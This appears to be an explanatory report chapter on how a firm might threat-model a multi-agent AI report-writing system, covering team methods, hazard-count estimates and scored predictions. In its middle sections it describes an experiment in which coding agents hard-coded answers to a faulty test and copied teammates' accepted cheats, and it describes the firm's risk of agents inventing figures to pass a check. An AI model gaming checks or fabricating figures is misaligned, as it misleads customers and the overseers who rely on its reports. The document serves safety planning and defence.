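The facilitator first gives everyone a one-page description of the system and twenty minutes to write down, alone, what could go wrong. They do this before seeing any checklist, card or past incident. The inspection and brainstorming experiments support having people work alone first, and the fault-tree experiments are a reason to keep the cards for later.

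None of these experiments involved threats to an AI system. Everyone in the Blip study worked from memory first, so the study can't show that this order helped. Still, twenty minutes is little enough time to be worth spending even if the benefit is uncertain.

The solitary lists can also show that the diagram's scope is too narrow. If the office worker writes "customer orders too much stock because of a wrong report" and the diagram ends where the report leaves the firm, the diagram is too narrow, as the warfarin map was. Someone who belongs to neither team should therefore compare the diagram with past incidents and list every topic that a session sets aside. For the new system, the diagram should include the customers, the company that supplies the language model, and the shared folder, which is easy to forget because it looks like just storage.

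### Two teams and a rough count of what both missed

Next, the firm splits the participants into two teams that don't talk to each other until both have handed in their lists. Each team needs someone who knows the customers and someone who knows how language models fail. Team A draws a data flow diagram and works through STRIDE and a catalogue of AI threats. Team B draws a control diagram and uses STPA. The teams draw separate diagrams so that anything one diagram leaves out doesn't limit both teams.

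A second team is useful mainly because the hospital teams' lists overlapped so little. The methods should have different starting points, because the three AI methods applied to the company e-mail system all began with a similar diagram and missed the same five OWASP categories. A language model could supply a third list, but it shouldn't replace one of the teams, because nobody has shown that it would notice what people in the firm know from experience.

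Suppose Team A lists 20 hazards, Team B lists 25, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 35 different hazards. The capture-recapture formula used for the warfarin workshops puts the total at about 49, so about 14 have not been found.

That figure depends on what counts as the same hazard. Team A might have written "agent invents figures" and Team B "writer fills a gap when the scan is unreadable". The estimate of unfound hazards rises to 29 if a strict scorer accepts only 7 matches, and falls to 6 with 13 matches. The firm should have two people match the lists separately and report the range.

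The true number is probably higher than 14, for the same reasons as in the warfarin study. The two teams work for the same firm, read the same one-page description and have probably heard the same stories about AI, so their searches aren't fully independent. Some hazards may also be so unfamiliar that neither team had a real chance of finding them. If there were 20 such hazards, the lists would be the same and the formula would still give 14. The firm should remove false entries before it counts the hazards.

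### Past incidents as a second check

The facilitator brings out the cards and incident reports only after the lists are in, partly because a vivid recent incident can narrow people's thinking. The reports can then remind people of familiar failures, such as omitted doses, which the antibiotic teams left off their lists.

Incidents also give the firm a rough measure of recall. Suppose an employee who has not seen the lists searches the firm's complaints and a public incident database and finds eight relevant kinds of failure. If the combined list of 35 includes five of them, the teams have missed three kinds of failure that somebody has already experienced. They probably missed at least as large a share of the failures that haven't happened yet.

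The Farsight and RiskLens studies give some support for showing people past incidents, but neither tested whether people should see the incidents before or after making their own lists.

### Tests and predictions

Thirty-five hazards are too many to test thoroughly in two months. The firm should test every hazard that could do a customer serious harm, however unlikely it seems, and then the most likely of the rest. Ranking hazards by severity multiplied by likelihood could put the most serious ones at the bottom of the list, as happened with the wrong-patient failure in the hospital studies.

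Each test needs a person responsible for it and a result, agreed in advance, that would delay the launch. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 for deception and held the model back, but it had no such test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now commit in their frameworks to testing the specific scenarios their threat modeling identifies. The results should also be used to update the list. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 developers scored above 10 percent on feeding the findings of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, back into their risk models.

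The firm should also write down its predictions in a form that someone can check later. "Agents may invent figures" is too vague. A better entry would be "There is a 20 percent chance that, by June 30, at least one report in our monthly sample will contain a figure that isn't in the customer's documents."

On June 30, an employee scores the entry by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The entry scores 0.04 if no such figure turned up and 0.64 if one did. Forecasters call the average of these scores over many predictions a *Brier score*, and lower is better. Someone who always answered "50 percent" would score 0.25. The score covers only the failures on the list, so the firm should also count failures that nobody listed.

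To score the exercise fairly, the firm should have an employee check a random sample of reports against the original documents instead of waiting for complaints, because customers may never notice an invented figure. The firm should also log the attempts that its safeguards block, so that a correct warning isn't counted as a false alarm.

### An experiment that neither team has seen

A recent experiment offers a way to check the two lists. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

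When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models, though not always as strongly. With gpt-5.6-terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 17 to 58 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

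The market research firm has built nearly the same situation. If one month's figure is unreadable, an honest report can't pass the check, because the remaining months don't add up to the total. A writer agent can pass by inserting whatever number makes up the difference. The report then goes into the shared folder, where the next writer agent with a bad scan finds it as an example to follow.

Would either team have listed this?

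STRIDE probably wouldn't have brought this failure to mind. An agent making up a number to pass a check might count as tampering, but the six categories suggest an attacker, and none suggests that one agent's behavior could spread to others. OWASP's misinformation category covers the made-up number but not other agents copying the behavior.

The appendix to the EU code comes closer. It lists "colluding" and poor coordination with other AI systems as tendencies a model might have, and interactions between AI systems as a source of risk. A team that read these entries would at least have discussed the agents as a group. But the agents in the experiment made no agreement with each other, and a team that took collusion literally would look for secret messages. A lenient scorer could still count the category as a hit.

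With STPA, Team B would have asked what happens if the check accepts a report it should reject. The obvious answer is that a customer receives a bad report. To get further, the team would have had to notice that the label "accepted" also reaches the other agents, which it could have seen only if someone had drawn an arrow from the shared folder back to them. Slovic and colleagues' cue about a single event that disables several safeguards might also have helped, since the firm may be counting on twelve agents not to make the same mistake.

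After reading Vaid's results, it is easy to write a direct cue such as "What will the other agents do when they see that one of them got away with it?" Someone could have written a more general version beforehand: "What can each agent see of the others' work, and what might it pick up from them?"

The participants may matter more than the cue. Vaid expected accepted cheats to spread because psychologists had found that people are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. An office manager who has seen one tolerated shortcut become everyone's habit could have made the same guess without knowing anything about language models.

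This checks only one hazard, which we chose because the result was striking, so we can't estimate recall from it. The check also becomes less useful as people hear about the experiment. A team that met in December 2026 could have found it with a web search.

### Why the team would still have to test it

Even a team that foresaw the spread of cheating could easily have chosen the wrong remedy, such as having a reviewer reject the cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one the record showed as accepted.

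Vaid predicted that acceptance would drive the copying. Acceptance did increase it, but most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had labeled rejected. Readers can easily see where the results differed from the prediction, because Vaid wrote down a predicted range for each hypothesis before running each experiment. The firm could also write down its predicted ranges before running its exercise.

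The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the firm can't assume that its own agents would behave the same way. It could find out in a day or two by giving 50 writer agents a scan with a missing month and a folder containing one accepted report with a made-up figure, and giving another 50 the same scan and a folder with only honest reports. If many more agents in the first group invent a figure, the firm has the problem. If none in the first group do, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, because at that rate 50 attempts would produce no cases about one time in twenty.

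If the test shows a problem, the firm could follow Vaid's suggestion and label work as accepted only after it passes a second check that the agents can't see, such as comparing each figure with the scan. The firm could also let agents submit an incomplete report without failing, or close the shared folder. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the copying, so the firm would have to test that too.

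### Which steps have evidence from AI?

| Step | Main reason for it | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| List threats alone first | Experiments on inspections, brainstorming and fault trees | None that compares the order |
| Review the scope | The warfarin workshops missed dangers outside their map | Indirect: three methods missed five categories that their diagrams hid |
| Use two teams with different methods | Hospital teams' lists overlapped by about a third | None with separate teams |
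| Add incidents afterwards | Hospital teams left out failures that had already happened | Weak: two tools that show incidents helped users list more harms or feel better about their plans |
| Test the important threats | Developers foresaw some failures but didn't test for them | Moderate: case histories from developers, and Vaid's experiments |
| Record and score predictions | People overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was | None for a deployed AI system |

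Most of the procedure is therefore inferred from other fields, and nobody has tested the six steps together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, notes that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. Testing threats has the strongest support because the evidence comes from what AI systems did. The case for using two teams is the weakest in one respect, because that is the most expensive step without direct evidence from AI.

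### Is it worth the trouble?

With two teams of four people, twenty minutes of solitary work and a three-hour session take about 27 person-hours. The diagrams, the incident search and the tests would add another 40, bringing the total to almost two weeks of one person's work. That is reasonable for a system that sends figures to hundreds of customers, but excessive for one that sorts the firm's own newsletters. For the newsletter system, two people could each spend an hour listing hazards, compare their lists and test the two worst hazards. They would still benefit from searching separately, but with such short lists, their estimate of how many hazards they had missed would be close to worthless.

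A more worrying objection is that the exercise could make the system seem safer than it is. The teams may become as confident as the warfarin participants were, and a binder with 35 hazards and a completed test plan may reassure a manager too. To counter this, the firm can put the estimated number of unfound hazards on the first page, next to the number found, and can start with a small group of customers because of that estimate. We don't know whether seeing the estimate would make managers more cautious, and some may treat "about 14" as more exact than it is.

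Critics can also say that exercises produce documents instead of changes. Regulation could make this worse if companies write scenarios mainly to satisfy a regulator. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company kept its commitments. They also acknowledge that detailed public commitments can expose a company to legal liability, and lawyers may object to a dated list of predicted failures for the same reason. A worried company could give the list to an outside reviewer, who would score it later and publish only the result.

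Changes can follow an exercise, as they did at New York City Cyber Command. The market research firm could set a deadline for making changes and have someone who wasn't on either team count the permissions removed, checks added and features delayed by then. If two exercises in a row produce no changes, the firm should spend the time testing the agents instead.
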